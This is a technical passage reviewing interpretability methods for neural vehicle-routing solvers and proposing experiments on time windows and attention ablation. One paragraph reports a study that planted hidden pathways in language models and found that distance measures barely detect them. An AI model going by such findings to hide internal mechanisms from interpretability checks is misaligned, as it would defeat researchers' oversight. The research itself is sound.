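A tour has to end where it began, so when the start appears to be on the opposite side, it often makes sense to visit the remaining stops in reverse. LEHD tended to do this, but POMO usually works clockwise around the start node regardless, and Askari and colleagues conclude that the start node's direction has little influence on POMO's choices.

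When the depot's vector was replaced in the same way on the capacity problem with 500 customers, LEHD's same-order score fell from 0.50 at the smallest angles to 0.12 at the largest. POMO's score was between 0.08 and 0.17 at every angle, so the replacement disrupted its routes even when the new vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the original. A similar test on CaDA could show whether its routes depend less on the depot's vector when routes are open, which the plot of attention to the depot cannot show.

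### States the network never meets

An intervention can produce a combination of internal values that never occurs on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural two-entry vectors fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found that three widely used intervention methods produce unnatural combinations like this.

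An intervention can produce internal states that don't occur on real inputs. These states are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but misleading if they activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, because the intervention can then give the expected result for the wrong reason.

Askari and colleagues checked how far steering moved LEHD's vectors. In the main experiment, the vectors became 6 per cent longer on average, and their cosine similarity to the originals was 0.97. The random changes are a useful control because they show that a change of that size is not enough by itself to shift the decision.

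However, closeness to natural vectors is only weak reassurance. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to interventions. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, two measures of distance from natural vectors identified those that had worked through a planted pathway with an AUC of between 0.21 and 0.62, at best a little better than guessing.

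It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary networks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one task and one type of intervention. Liu and Chen detect such cases by limiting later neurons to their range on natural inputs and measuring how much of the effect disappears. The same check would be possible for LEHD.

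Some interventions largely avoid the problem. Moving a customer on the map gives the solver another ordinary instance, as long as the new location is plausible. Replacing LEHD's start node is also fairly safe, because the decoder then receives nearly the same information as it would if the route had begun at the other node.

### Counterfactual tests of constraints

Researchers have also changed the input to investigate which constraint led to a decision. *RouteExplainer* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example for routing. To explain why a vehicle went from B to C instead of D, the system keeps the route up to B, forces the trip to D and uses a conventional solver to complete the route. It then compares the two routes' lengths and the number of stops each can still serve.

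Kikuta and colleagues also labelled each move by its apparent purpose. For a single vehicle with time windows, they kept the route up to that move and solved the rest without the windows. If the next stop stayed the same, they labelled the move as serving route length, and otherwise as serving the time windows. With 50 stops, 65 per cent of moves in the training data had the time-window label. A transformer trained to predict the labels had a macro-F1 of about 93 per cent and labelled 10,000 routes in about a second instead of four minutes.

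These labels describe only the route and the problem, so a solver that reached the same route by luck would receive the same labels. They could still help researchers choose which decisions to test in an experiment on CaDA, because taking time windows into account is more useful where removing them would change the best next stop.

Afifi (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, examines the network's own decisions. The method divides responsibility for a choice among capacity, time windows and location:

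Λ_k = λ_k · Σ |x · ∂ log p / ∂x|

The sum runs over the inputs x that belong to constraint family k, and p is the probability of the chosen stop. The factor λ_k comes from a simplified version of the problem and measures how much the best cost would change if those constraints were slightly looser. Setting every λ_k to 1 gives an ordinary gradient method.

To test these attributions, Afifi searched for small input changes that made the solver choose a different stop. The search tried 128 random changes per decision, each to one type of input, and kept the smallest that changed the choice. A separate constraint solver then certified that the altered instance still had a feasible solution. This filtering matters because only 19.3 per cent of unfiltered random changes passed even basic checks. Many of the others made a demand negative or put a time window's end before its start.

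On the time-window problem with 50 customers, the search found certified changes for 344 of 384 decisions. The family with the highest Λ_k matched the family of the smallest change in 97 per cent of these cases, compared with 75 per cent for the gradient method.

This is weak evidence about time windows, because location was the top family in the search results under every setting tested. A method that always returned "location" might have scored just as well. The comparison also depends on how one weighs a change in position against a change in time. Changing a time window can also make the solver choose another stop simply because the mask removes its original choice.

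Afifi ran a more targeted search in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*. At 32 to 49 per cent of steps, it found a change that either led to another choice or made an infeasible stop feasible. This rate combines seven kinds of change, so it does not show how often a later closing time was enough.

### A proposed experiment: moving one time window

No published study appears to have recorded the attention weight, the decoder's scores and the route while moving a customer's time window across the point where an edge becomes illegal. The experiment below would do this for CaDA.

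In the earlier example, customers i and j are 0.5 apart and i opens at 1.00. Shifting j's whole window earlier reduces the slack from i to j by the size of the shift, while the distance stays fixed.

| Window of j | Slack from i to j | Slack from j to i |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 to 2.19 | 0.36 | −1.64 |
| 1.68 to 1.87 | 0.04 | −1.32 |
| 1.60 to 1.79 | −0.04 | −1.24 |

The edge from i to j becomes illegal when j opens before 1.64. The altered instances are as natural as the original if j's opening time stays within the range that CaDA's generator uses. Changing the window's length would be riskier, since Luo and colleagues found that solvers do worse when constraints are tighter or looser than in training.

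The first measurement is the attention weight A_ij, as a share of i's attention to other customers. A change in this weight as j's window moves could be a response to j's opening time alone. A customer k with the same window and service time as i, but only 0.3 from j, provides a control. The edge from k to j is legal as long as j opens no earlier than 1.44. If attention reflects slack, A_ij should change most near 1.64 and A_kj near 1.44. If both change at the same opening time, the head's attention probably doesn't depend on travel time.

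The first layer cannot show such a threshold, because its score between i and j changes at a constant rate as the window moves. In later layers, the location of a threshold could also show which deadline rule the network has learned. If l_j were the latest time to start service, the edge from i would become illegal at 1.47 instead of 1.64.

The second measurement is the decoder's score for j before masking. The researcher sends the vehicle from the depot to i, where it finishes at 1.16, and then records the scores. The researcher can give the network the new window while the mask still uses the old one, so that any change in the scores must come from the network. The results are easiest to interpret while the edge is legal, because training doesn't directly adjust the scores of masked stops.

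The score for j may rise as slack approaches zero, because the vehicle would wait less at j and j's deadline is close. A good solver's attention and scores could therefore move in opposite directions.

| Attention changes near zero slack | Scores change | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | attention reflects slack and the solver uses the window, though not necessarily through these weights |
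| yes | no | the solver encodes slack, but there is no sign that it uses it for this decision |
| no | yes | the solver uses the window in some other way, which an attention plot would miss |
| no | no | no evidence either way, especially if j was never a likely next stop |

The third measurement uses the finished route. The researcher solves each altered instance with both CaDA and HGS-PyVRP and compares the optimality gaps. If CaDA's route changes but the gap grows, CaDA is responding to the window but not planning well around it. Testing 21 window positions on 1,000 instances would take CaDA less than a minute and HGS-PyVRP about three and a half hours, at the speeds Li and colleagues report.

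### A proposed experiment: removing attention on illegal edges

Moving a customer's time window shows whether attention and decisions respond to the constraint, but not whether the decisions depend on the attention weights. A researcher can test that dependence by setting some weights to zero, rescaling the rest of the row and measuring how much longer the routes become. The feasibility mask stays on, so every plan still satisfies the constraints.

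The effect of deleting illegal edges must be compared with the effect of deleting legal edges of equal weight. Suppose customer i has attention weights of 0.08 and 0.05 on two illegal edges, and the same weights on two legal edges. Deleting either pair removes 0.13 of i's attention and multiplies the remaining weights by 1/0.87, or about 1.15. The two deletions then differ only in which customers' information is lost. The pairs should also be similar in distance and in the length of their value vectors.

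Removing a fixed share of each row's attention, such as 5 per cent, and skipping rows without enough legal edges allows a fairer comparison than removing all the illegal edges. An average customer has about twice as many illegal edges as legal ones, so the legal edges may not have enough weight to match a full removal.

CaDA's gap is about 1.5 per cent on time-window problems with 50 customers. If it rose to 3.0 per cent without the legal edges but only to 1.6 per cent without the illegal ones, this would support Li and colleagues' view that attention to legal edges is more useful. If the gap rose more without the illegal edges, the solver would be relying on information about customers the vehicle cannot reach next, and low attention to them would not be a sign of understanding. Equal increases would mean that these weights matter but that legality makes no difference.

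If neither removal had much effect, the solver might not need the weights, or information about j might reach i by another path. The sparse branch is one possible path, so the researcher should remove the same edges there too. The information could also pass through the depot, the constraint prompt or a third customer.

A further control is to switch off the time windows and remove the same edges from the same instances, again matching the weights. The labels "legal" and "illegal" then have no meaning, so if removing the two groups still has different effects, something other than the time windows is responsible, such as the customers' locations.

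The main risk is that setting attention weights to zero produces internal states that never occurred in training. The softmax in the global branch never produces a weight of exactly zero, and small disturbances can build up over six layers. Removing legal edges of equal weight partly controls for this, but removing one group of edges could still disturb the network more for reasons unrelated to time windows. Repeating the test with 2, 5 and 10 per cent of attention removed would show whether the result depends on a large disturbance.

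Retraining the solver without the edges would avoid unfamiliar states, but it would test whether a network can learn to do without them. Yu and colleagues retrained solvers to compare two rules for decoder attention, and the encoder in *Learn to Design the Heuristics for Vehicle Routing Problem* (2020) can leave out edges that violate travel-time constraints to save computation. Neither approach shows whether CaDA, as trained, depends on its attention to illegal edges.

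A less disruptive alternative combines the two proposed experiments. The researcher runs the solver on the instance with j's window moved and saves j's value vectors. The researcher then runs the solver on the original instance, replacing only the value vectors that i receives from j with the saved ones and keeping all the attention weights and the mask the same. If the decoder's scores change, the decision depends on information about j's window that passes along the edge from j to i. Because the substitute vectors come from an ordinary instance, the network is less likely to enter a state that never arose in training.
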